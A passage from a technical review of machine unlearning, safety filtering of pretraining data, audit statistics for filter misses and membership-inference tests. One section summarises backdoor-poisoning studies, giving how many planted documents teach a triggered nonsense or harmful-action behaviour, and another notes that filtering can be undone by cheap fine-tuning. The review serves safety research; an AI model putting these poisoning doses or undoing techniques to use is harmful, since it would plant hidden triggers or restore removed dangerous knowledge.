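| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

The DELETE method erased almost all of the model's ability to recognise the other fish. Average accuracy over all 99 retained classes largely hides this loss, falling only from about 85% to 79%. Something similar happened with a text classifier that had learned from data in which toxic comments about LGBTQ people were labelled "normal". When SalUn removed the effect of those labels, the classifier's accuracy on harmless comments about the same group fell from 95.5% to 57.6%.

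Cheng and colleagues' method limits the damage in two stages. It first raises the loss on the unwanted examples while holding the loss on unrelated data steady. It then repairs performance on the related examples, after removing from each update the part that would affect the other two groups. This works well in the fish experiment, but the developer has to know which examples are related, which is the same problem as finding clusters. The method also removes more than exact unlearning would. A model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish, because it would have learned from the other four classes. Cheng and colleagues say they want performance on the forgotten data to be as low as possible and are not trying to imitate retraining.

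Language models show the same pattern. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), the model lost more accuracy on retained examples that were closer to the forgotten ones in its internal representations. *PreUnlearn* (2026) points to evidence that standard tests of general knowledge can miss such damage. According to *RA$^2$* (2026), a model may still answer ordinary questions well but become unstable when a harmless prompt mentions something closely related to the removed topic. A developer who removed knowledge of dangerous viruses would therefore need to test the model on vaccines as well as history and arithmetic.

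These results show that damage is concentrated near the forgotten data, but they don't show that overlapping representations inside the model cause it. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested whether they do in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For a part of training that varied across the models, they let biology articles update only a small set of parameters, which separated the model's representations of biology from those of other subjects. They then made each model unlearn biology.

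At the same level of forgetting, the models with the most separation had about four times less damage to other knowledge under two methods. Under a third, they had about 1.3 times less, a difference within the margin of error. The special training may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes some of the damage. It also suggests that a developer who expects to remove a subject later could prepare for the removal during training.

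Entanglement also affects which facts survive unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built networks of the people and things mentioned together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They scored each question by how closely the names in it were connected to the central figures. Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters were more likely to answer higher-scoring questions correctly (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). Training the models to give generic replacements weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Directly lowering the probability of the unwanted text made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25.

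So well-connected facts were the most likely to survive the first method and the least likely to survive the second. The correlations are modest, and even the strongest accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so the score is a poor guide to whether any single fact will survive. It is more useful for designing tests, because if an auditor asks only about poorly connected facts after the first method, the removal will look more complete than it is.

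### Three claims about removal

Much of the confusion about unlearning arises because the word is used for different aims. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. They imagine a shape classifier and a request to remove one star and two circles, when the training data contains several other circles but few other stars. After perfect untraining, the model gets the star wrong but still recognises the circles, whereas after unlearning it recognises neither shape.

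For web documents it helps to add a claim about content between these two. Write A for the training procedure, D for the training data, x for one record, C for the cluster of documents that share its content, and B for every document that contributes to an ability. The three claims then compare the altered model with different retrained models:

| Claim | The model should resemble |
|---|---|
| This record is gone | A(D \ x) |
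| This content is gone | A(D \ C) |
| This ability is gone | A(D \ B) |

The claim about a record needs either a proof or a reliable account of how the developer retrained the model, because the model's answers alone cannot settle it. Liu and colleagues' retrained models met this standard for the exact sequences deleted, yet they still completed many of those sequences. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make the converse point in *Position* that a model can score well on many unlearning benchmarks by refusing every question about the deleted data, without resembling a retrained model. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods judged against retraining. The TOFU benchmark fits this use because it includes a retrained model for comparison, although some later studies leave the comparison out.

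To support a claim about content, a developer has to remove the near-duplicates and paraphrases as well, and then test the model. The five-token filter is encouraging for wording, since the few completions that remained after it were mostly predictable. There is much less evidence about facts, because Liu and colleagues tested only whether models reproduced the exact words. A retrained model could have failed every completion and still been able to state every fact on the deleted pages. Repeating the experiment with questions about those facts, and with paraphrases removed too, would show how much more a developer has to delete.

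Claims about an ability are the hardest to support by deletion because, as Triantafillou and colleagues accept, people can rarely list everything in B. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the model can no longer answer those problems but still solves similar ones, the data may have taught it a general skill that remains. Whether that skill should be removed depends on whether a model retrained without the solutions would have it. But a safety team would want a dangerous ability removed in either case.

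The evidence therefore has to come from testing the model, including trying to bring the ability back. Models altered to forget content often do badly on these tests. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that they tend to recover the content after fine-tuning on harmless data, which ideally would not happen with a retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, resisted extensive further training on biothreat text. For dangerous abilities, the best results so far come from keeping the material out of training.

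## How complete must a safety filter be, and how can its misses be counted?

A developer who filters dangerous material out of training data needs to estimate how many harmful documents the filter misses, and how many a model must train on before it learns what the developer wants to prevent. Both estimates depend on how the documents relate to one another. A classifier that fails on one lecture transcript will probably fail on others by the same lecturer, so its misses tend to come in clusters.

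### What an audit with no misses proves

Suppose an auditor collects 3,000 documents that experts consider harmful, runs the filter on them, and finds that it catches every one. It may still miss harmful documents elsewhere. If it misses a fraction p of them and the n documents in the audit are independent, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

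(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. With 3,000 independent documents, the limit is about 0.1%.

Now suppose the documents come from 60 sources, 50 from each, and the filter either catches everything from a source or misses everything. The auditor has in effect tested only 60 cases, so the limit is 3/60, or about 5%. In a corpus with 100,000 harmful documents, raising the limit from 0.1% to 5% raises the number of misses it allows from 100 to 5,000.

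Most filters probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a filter works perfectly on most sources but misses a fraction f of the documents from each bad source. If all sources are the same size, the 95% limit on the overall miss rate is

p = f · (1 − 0.05^(1/60)) / (1 − (1 − f)^50).

The bracketed term in the numerator is the limit for 60 independent cases. The denominator is the chance that 50 documents from a bad source include at least one miss.

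| Share missed within a bad source (f) | 95% limit on the overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.49% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 4.9% |

In this model, f is also roughly the intraclass correlation of the misses. An auditor who finds no misses can't estimate f, because all 3,000 results are the same and even the cluster-robust variance is zero. The auditor could get a rough idea of f by repeating the audit with a deliberately weaker filter and checking whether its misses share sources.

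### Sampling sources

The limit of 0.1% would hold despite clustering if the auditor could draw 3,000 harmful documents at random from the corpus. But nobody has a list of the harmful documents in a web corpus, so if one document in 10,000 is harmful, the auditor would have to read about 30 million random documents to find 3,000. Auditors therefore tend to test filters on existing collections of harmful documents, which may come from only a few kinds of source.

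O'Brien and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* that their blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in their test data. The data consisted of about 2,400 biology papers, three rewritten versions of each (as a lecture transcript, an article or an exam), and about 1,000 web pages. The researchers kept all versions of a paper together when they split the data, so they never tested a filter on a rewrite of a paper it had trained on. However, the papers all came from one database of biomedical research, and the web pages were all ones the blocklist had already flagged, so they couldn't reveal any pages it misses. The 98% is therefore good evidence of how well the blocklist works on scientific papers, but weak evidence for the rest of the web.

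A better audit samples sources at random. The auditor first lists places where harmful material might appear, grouping them by any shared feature that could make the filter miss the whole group, such as website, author, language or format. If every source is equally likely to be drawn, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of sources where the filter fails, but one large forum could still hold most of the misses. If a source's chance of being drawn is proportional to the number of harmful documents in it, which the auditor may have to guess, the rule instead limits the share of harmful documents that are in failing sources.

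Reading a few documents from many sources gives a lower limit on the miss rate than reading many documents from a few sources. When the filter misses half the documents in a bad source, finding no misses in 50 documents from each of 60 sources puts an upper limit of 2.4% on the miss rate. Finding none in five documents from each of 600 sources lowers that limit to about 0.26% for the same amount of reading. A claim about one kind of source also needs enough sources of that kind. If only ten of the 60 sources are in languages other than English and the filter passes or fails whole sources, finding no misses is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% in those languages.

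When the audit finds a miss, the auditor should check similar sources, since the filter probably missed related material there too. After the developer repairs the filter, the auditor needs to test it on newly drawn sources, because a repair that works on the old ones may not work on others.

An auditor can also search for harmful documents among those the filter passed. This tests the developer's own corpus, but it takes a lot of reading. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist passed about 375 million documents. If an auditor read a random 3,000 of these and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of them, or 375,000 documents, could still be harmful. To lower that limit to 1,000 documents, the auditor would have to read more than a million. A language model could do the reading, but it may misjudge the same documents the filter did.

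Shared blind spots also lead developers to undercount misses when they use the common shortcut of comparing two filters. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmful documents, 900 of them in English, and each filter independently catches 90% of the English ones and none of the others. Each filter catches 810 documents, including 729 that both catch. Because the second filter caught 90% of what the first one caught, the developer infers that it catches 90% of all harmful documents and that the total is 810 / 0.9 = 900. The filters together caught 891, so the developer estimates that they missed nine documents. They actually missed 109, including all 100 that are not in English.

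### What Deep Ignorance removed

Trained models give more direct evidence of how complete a filter must be. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers, and trained the second-stage classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional text. The table gives the models' scores on questions about the biothreat stand-in topics, where guessing gets 25%, and on general knowledge.

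| Filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion test, the researchers don't show the model the options, and they check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

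The filter that restored documents the classifier judged harmless worked about as well as the stricter one that removed everything the blocklist flagged. The filtered models still scored about ten points above guessing on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learned tricks for such tests, could draw on ordinary biology, or had trained on relevant documents that the filters missed.

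By a rough calculation, nearly 80,000 relevant documents may have got through the filter. The most lenient classifier setting removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. The estimate assumes that all of these were relevant and that the blocklist caught 98% of relevant web pages. Both assumptions are doubtful, but if the estimate is even roughly right, tens of thousands of leftover documents were too few for the model to learn this material well.

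O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one size of model, trained it only on text, and tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, stopped filtered models from using dangerous information in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

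*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes an experiment on the same models' resistance to fine-tuning. After 293 steps, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training examples and the unfiltered one 68.9%. When the researchers first rescaled some of the filtered model's parameters, without changing its outputs, that model reached 69.3%, so its slow start was not due only to missing information. The experiment covers early training and doesn't show that the model would regain dangerous knowledge equally fast.

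The same paper proves that complete filtering leaves the model with no information about the harmful documents, but the proof assumes that the harmful documents are independent of the safe ones. This assumption can fail on the web, where a harmless-looking summary can pass the filter and carry information from the harmful paper it summarises.

Developers may be able to make models more resistant to relearning filtered material by doing more than filtering the data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained models during pretraining to predict such text badly. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

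### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Unwanted text often appears inside harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, which learned some French although it was trained on English pages, a few of which quoted French phrases. A document filter must either discard such pages or leave the phrases in. The study instead used a classifier that judges each token in its context. Training then ignores the model's errors in predicting the flagged tokens, and one version of the method also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

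The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping their knowledge of biology. To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered models, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computation if they had filtered documents, and less than 1/7,000 if they had replaced tokens. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability.

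The factor of 7,000 exaggerates the practical difference, because token filtering directly interferes with predicting medical text. Both kinds of filter brought models close to guessing on two medical exams, though token filtering did somewhat better on one. Its advantage was clearer when models wrote free answers to health questions. Undoing document filtering took about 1.5 times as much medical text as undoing a standard unlearning method, compared with 13 times for token replacement.

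When the researchers flipped the classifier's labels at random, the first few errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors mattered progressively less. They could compensate for a poor classifier by removing far more text, but this also made the models worse at everything else. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity to errors in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they tried to prevent a small model trained on English and Spanish stories from learning Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text.

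These experiments used artificially scattered errors, but real misses cluster. Suppose a subject has 20 topics with 1,000 documents each, and a filter misses 5% of them. Scattered misses would leave about 50 documents on every topic, while clustered misses could all be on one topic, leaving all 1,000 of its documents in place. A model might then perform as well on that topic as if there had been no filter, while its average score on the subject barely changed.

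Training can also reduce the effect of misses. Shilov and colleagues let documents labelled as biology update only a small, dedicated part of a model, then deleted that part. Biology documents that the labelling missed tended to update the same part, so deleting it also removed much of what the model had learned from them. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, though training took about 6% more computation. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that a related method also removed abilities far better than filtering when only part of the data had labels.

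### How many documents can teach a behaviour

The number of harmful documents in a training corpus can matter more than their share of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught models a simple hidden behaviour, producing nonsense after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A hundred documents were too few. The number of harmful documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers taught other triggered behaviours, including during fine-tuning.

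Planted documents are hard to filter because the person who plants them can disguise them all in the same way. A filter that misses one of 250 such documents will probably miss the other 249, and an audit won't reveal these misses if it includes no source with that disguise.

Later work partly confirms the result. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of an unusual behaviour mixed with clean ones. With 1,500 examples of the behaviour, its peak rate stayed between 42% and 62% however much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, the rate fell as clean data reduced their share to fewer than one per batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update). The smallest number of examples needed to produce the behaviour also seemed to depend on the batch size, so there may be no fixed threshold for a behaviour.

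More complicated behaviours seem to need far more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers tried to teach a four-billion-parameter model to take harmful actions after a trigger. With 2,500 or 50,000 documents among 100 billion training tokens, the behaviour appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts after all later training, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. With 500,000 documents, it appeared on 20%. The researchers ran each test only once. Souly and colleagues had warned that they studied a narrow set of behaviours, and they had not tested whether these survive ordinary safety training.

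How complete a safety filter must be depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Two hundred and fifty documents that all teach one trigger resemble a cluster of semantic duplicates. The same number of documents could cover only a little of a scientific field, which consists of thousands of separate facts. A filter that misses 2% of the documents it targets may therefore be adequate against broad knowledge but useless against a planted trigger. It would also not help with subliminal learning, where no single document looks harmful.

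If the number of harmful documents left in a corpus matters, rather than their proportion, a fixed miss rate gives less protection as corpora grow. To leave at most 250 of 100,000 harmful documents, a filter can miss no more than 0.25% of them, and an auditor would need about 1,200 independent cases without a miss to support that claim. In a corpus 20 times larger with the same proportion of harmful documents, the filter could miss only 0.0125%, and the auditor would need 24,000 cases. If the filter passes or fails whole sources, each of those cases must come from a different source.

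### Comparing whole models

A developer can avoid counting misses by training one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then testing both. The documents don't need to be independent, because each training set is a fixed list and the comparison measures the combined effect of everything the filter removed. Any copies or paraphrases the filter missed are in both training sets, so the filtered model's score reflects whatever it learned from them.

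The comparison needs repeated training runs, because even two models trained on the same data differ. If their scores vary with a standard deviation of s and the developer trains r models on each dataset, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/r). With only one model per dataset, the developer can't estimate s. Souly and colleagues trained three models for each of their 24 main configurations, and Roland and colleagues trained three per method in their smallest experiment. O'Brien and colleagues released only one model for each filter.

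A test score also varies with the choice of questions. O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test has 868 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points if the questions are independent, and more if many of them test the same facts. The choice of questions could explain the differences of one or two points between filters, but not the drop of about eight points after filtering.

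Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, compared filters of different widths on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close evolutionary relatives from other organisms, much as a text filter might remove paraphrases. Narrower filters removed only the proteins of certain viruses. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins, and it did almost no damage to performance on other proteins. Comparing filters in this way is a more useful guide to completeness than a miss rate because it shows how much each extra round of removal achieves.

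Their tests also show why clustered evaluations can mislead. Filtering the largest model's training data lowered its average score on 31 sets of laboratory measurements of viral proteins. About half of the total drop came from six sets on retroviruses, the only family with a clear decline, so the average drop is weak evidence about viruses in general.

Permitted data can teach a model part of what a filter removes, even if the filter is perfect. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins alone, the model closed between a third and two thirds of its gap to the original unfiltered model on viral proteins. In Roland and colleagues' work on children's stories, one model trained without any stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as the unfiltered model had after 65% of its training.

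Filtering was also cheap to undo for someone with the right data. Training on the removed proteins restored the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences for less than $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 by the same measure. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since the benchmark and datasets they used had cost over $200,000 to make. This obstacle is much smaller for biological models because protein sequences are mostly public.

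### Whether larger models need stricter filters

Developers can rarely afford to train their largest model twice, so they extrapolate from smaller ones. The trend so far looks encouraging, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in the token-filtering study, in protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and in Roland and colleagues' language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

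But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen even as the filtered models improve. From the smallest to the largest of Maiwald and colleagues' models, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one. A safety claim usually concerns what the filtered model can do, and the largest filtered model was more capable than the smallest.

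*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* warns that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous abilities from a few samples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering, since they learn more from each example. Researchers could test this by training models of increasing size on filtered data with the same number of harmful documents put back. In one version, these documents would be scattered over many sources and topics, and in another they would come from a single cluster. If larger models learned the ability from fewer leftover documents, developers would need stricter filters for each new generation. If the clustered version taught more than the scattered one, an audit would have to report where the misses are as well as how many.

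## Do tests for training-data membership survive dependent data?

People outside a developer can rarely inspect its training data, so an author who suspects that a model trained on their book, or an auditor checking whether the developer removed a document, usually has to test the model. Most of these tests assume that the text in question is exchangeable with texts from outside the training data, which an outsider can rarely guarantee.

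### Early tests that detected dates

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The tester computes a score for the text and calls it a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, which tends to be lower for training text than for new text. Other scores adjust for how predictable the text is in itself, for example by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size. Researchers usually summarise a test's performance by its AUC, the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

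Some early membership tests seemed to work well on language models because they detected when a text was written. WikiMIA, a common benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared held-out Wikipedia articles with articles written after 2023, and the tests still told the two groups apart, even though the model had trained on neither. *SoK* (2024) reached a similar conclusion without using the language models. A classifier that used only word counts found strong differences between members and non-members in all six datasets that researchers had assembled after a model's release.

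Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the date problem by taking members from The Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. They ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and no AUC exceeded 0.6 except on computer code. One likely reason is that the models had trained on a huge corpus only about once. Another is that the non-members partly overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in a held-out Wikipedia text also occurred in the training data, and for code the figure was 76.9%.

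The tests can also miss near-duplicates of training data. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training texts, the tests classified the edited versions as non-members with high confidence, often higher than for real non-members. If a developer trained on a lightly edited copy of a document, the tests could therefore classify the original as a non-member.

Membership tests still perform weakly on better benchmarks. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members of the OLMo 2 training data on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-count check like the one in *SoK*, following work by Das and colleagues, then scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The best of 18 membership tests averaged an AUC of 0.68. A curated set of mathematics problems accounted for much of that score, and the same test averaged only 0.59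 on ordinary pretraining data. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed AUCs by up to 0.42, far more than the best test gained over guessing on matched data.

Even the 0.68 may partly measure duplication. Shi and colleagues discarded possible non-members if 20% or more of their 13-grams occurred in the training data. They could not apply this rule to members, whose text is all in the training data. The members may therefore include more templates and widely copied passages than the non-members, and a word-count classifier could miss this difference.

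### Matched controls and the conformal test

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that testers cannot know a membership test's false-positive rate without examples of how suspect documents would score if the model had not trained on them. Without a way to sample such examples, nobody can say how well any current or future membership test works in practice.

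Cooper and colleagues propose a test that states this requirement openly. The tester first fixes a way of scoring text, for example by giving the model 50 tokens of a passage and computing the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. The tester then collects N matched controls. These are texts from outside the training data that the tester selects in the same way as the suspect passage, with the same source, format and length. For a suspect passage s, the p-value is

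p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α in advance and concludes that the model memorised s from its training data only if p(s) ≤ α.

Cooper and colleagues adapt the proof from *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007). Suppose the model did not train on s. If the controls are well matched, the score of s is exchangeable with theirs, so s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest score) to N + 1. Without ties, the p-value is this rank divided by N + 1, so only the top r = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋ ranks give a p-value of α or less, where the brackets mean rounding down. The chance of a false positive is therefore r/(N + 1), which is at most α. If s ties with some controls, the formula treats them as scoring higher than s, which can only make a false positive less likely.

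With 999 controls and α = 1%, for example, r is 10, so at most nine controls may score as high as s. The scores need not be independent or follow any particular distribution. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so 99 controls cannot support a false-positive rate below 1%.

Good controls also keep a bad scoring method from leading to false claims of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-following model to repeat passages word for word. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from outside the training data. Because the controls scored just as high, the test does not support a claim of memorisation.

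### What the test can say about removal

Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as members, so the tester has to choose how similar a text must be to count, which is partly a convention. Liu and colleagues note that when checking for overlap between training data and test data, OpenAI used a shared 50-character string for GPT-4 and Meta used a shared run of eight tokens for Llama 3. If near-duplicates count, a positive result shows that the model trained on this text or something very close to it, but not which copy.

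Another kind of membership test compares models instead of texts. The tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without it, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. This test and the conformal test can correctly give different results for a page with ten copies. The copies make the page harder to detect with the reference-model test, just as they lower self-influence. The conformal test can still detect the text because its controls have no near-duplicates in the training data. The reference-model test is therefore suited to claims that a particular record was in the training data, while the conformal test is suited to claims that the record's content was there.

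Neither test is much use for proving that a developer removed something. If the developer correctly deletes one copy of a text, the conformal test may still give a positive result because other copies remain, just as Liu and colleagues' retrained models could complete deleted text. A negative result is also weak evidence of removal, because a test can miss most passages that are still in the training data. In Cooper and colleagues' experiment with 50-token continuations and a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the test detected fewer than 3% of passages known to be in the training data.

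### The Wikipedia experiment

The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, all in the training data of OLMo 2. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Given 50 tokens of each candidate, the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of them. The certified false-positive rate was 1.84%, so predictable text could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens for only 0.74% of the candidates, but the certified false-positive rate was 0.04%, so these longer matches are much stronger evidence of memorisation.

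A few contaminated controls can make the test miss many memorised passages, because controls that the model has memorised raise the threshold. Twelve of the 5,000 controls turned out to contain text from before 2024. At the strictest setting, where a passage has to score higher than every control, the estimated share of memorised passages was 0.44% with these twelve included and 3.06% without them.

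A mismatch between candidates and controls can have the opposite effect. The candidates are one to three years older than the controls, which is the same kind of gap as in WikiMIA but much smaller. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict, perhaps because they describe events after the model's training, the controls will score too low and the test will produce too many false positives. Cooper and colleagues describe their matching as a best effort. The word-count check from *SoK* would be an easy way to test how well the two groups match.

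### Testing a single book

Authors and publishers usually want to know about one particular book. Cooper and colleagues slide a window along the book and compute the probability that the model continues each 50-token passage with the exact next 50 tokens. The many resulting scores are not exchangeable, because neighbouring windows share most of their text and windows from the same paragraph are related even when they don't overlap. The book also was not sampled from a population of books, so the method gives no population error rate.

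Instead, they choose a control book by the same author, published after the model's training data ends, and use the score of its highest-scoring passage as the threshold. They first remove any passages that quote older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The table shows how much of each training book scored above the threshold in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

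| Book in the training data | Control book | Share above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | about 0% | about 0% |

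The thresholds were probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to generate, so a passage can count as memorised even if no user could ever obtain it. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

A single control book provides little statistical evidence when each book is treated as one cluster. If a model had trained on neither of two exchangeable books, each would be equally likely to contain the higher-scoring passage, so the smallest possible p-value with one control book is 1/2. A false-positive rate of 5% would require 19 control books. The size of the difference is more persuasive, because only one passage of *Killer Instinct* beat its control, while passages covering most of *The Da Vinci Code* did.

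Matching books by author controls for style and genre, and in two of the pairs for recurring characters, but the books may still differ in other ways. Dan Brown published *The Da Vinci Code* 22 years before its control, and his prose or subject matter may have become harder to predict since then, which would set the threshold too low. The threshold could also be too high, because a model trained on the first book may predict the names and settings of a sequel unusually well. A famous book is also likely to have many quotations and partial copies online, so a high score doesn't show that the developer used a particular file of the book. Authors who have died, such as Arthur Conan Doyle, will have no new book to use as a control.

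### When exchangeability fails

Conformal prediction relies on the same ranking argument, so theorems about its coverage also apply to the false-positive rate of the membership test. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit how much coverage can fall when the data are not exchangeable. Write Z for the sequence of n calibration items (the controls, in a membership test) followed by the new item, and Zⁱ for the same sequence with the new item and item i swapped. The user gives each calibration item a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. Coverage then falls short of its target by at most

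Σ wᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change their joint distribution, so the bound is zero. If the items are independent but follow different distributions, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distribution of item i and that of the new item.

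Suppose the target is 90% coverage and there are 99 independent calibration documents: 49 recent ones that follow the same distribution as the new document, and 50 older ones whose distributions are at a distance of 0.1 from it. With equal weights, the shortfall is at most 50 × 2 × 0.1 / 100, or 10 percentage points, so coverage is at least 80%. Giving the older documents a weight of 0.2 reduces the bound to 50 × 0.2 × 2 × 0.1 / 60, or about 3.3 points. But lower weights leave less data to calibrate with, which often widens the prediction intervals.

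The bound is much less reassuring for membership tests, which need very low false-positive rates. If the target is 0.1% and every control is only 0.01 away from the suspect passage, the bound allows a false-positive rate of about 2.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The bound is also almost uninformative about copies. Suppose one of 999 otherwise independent controls is an exact copy of the new document. Swapping the new document with any other control separates the two copies, which an observer could always detect. Nearly every distance is therefore 1, and so is the bound. Yet the copy does almost no harm. At α = 1%, it lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9%. The theorem is therefore most useful for gradual changes, such as a drift in writing style.

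For clusters, the better tool is the hierarchical method of Lee and colleagues, which gives every group the same total weight, including one share for the new item's own group. With K groups of controls, the p-value for a membership test becomes

p(s) = (1 + Σₖ qₖ) / (K + 1),

where qₖ is the share of controls in group k that score at least as high as s.

Suppose the controls come from nine websites, one with 920 pages and eight with 10 pages each. A suspect page from a tenth site scores higher than every page on the large site but higher than only half the pages on each small one. Of the 1,000 controls, 40 score higher than the suspect page, so the ordinary formula gives a p-value of 41/1,001, or about 4%. The hierarchical formula gives (1 + 8 × 0.5)/10, or 50%. The ordinary result looks convincing only because most of the controls came from one site that happens to have low scores.

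However, the number of groups now limits the test. With nine sites, no p-value can be below 10%, however many pages each site has. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* improves predictions when a few items from the new group are already available, as when an auditor knows that some pages on the suspect site were not in the training data. But unlike the original method, it assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its content. That assumption is doubtful for the web, where some of the largest groups of pages come from templates.

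### Why confidence intervals need more

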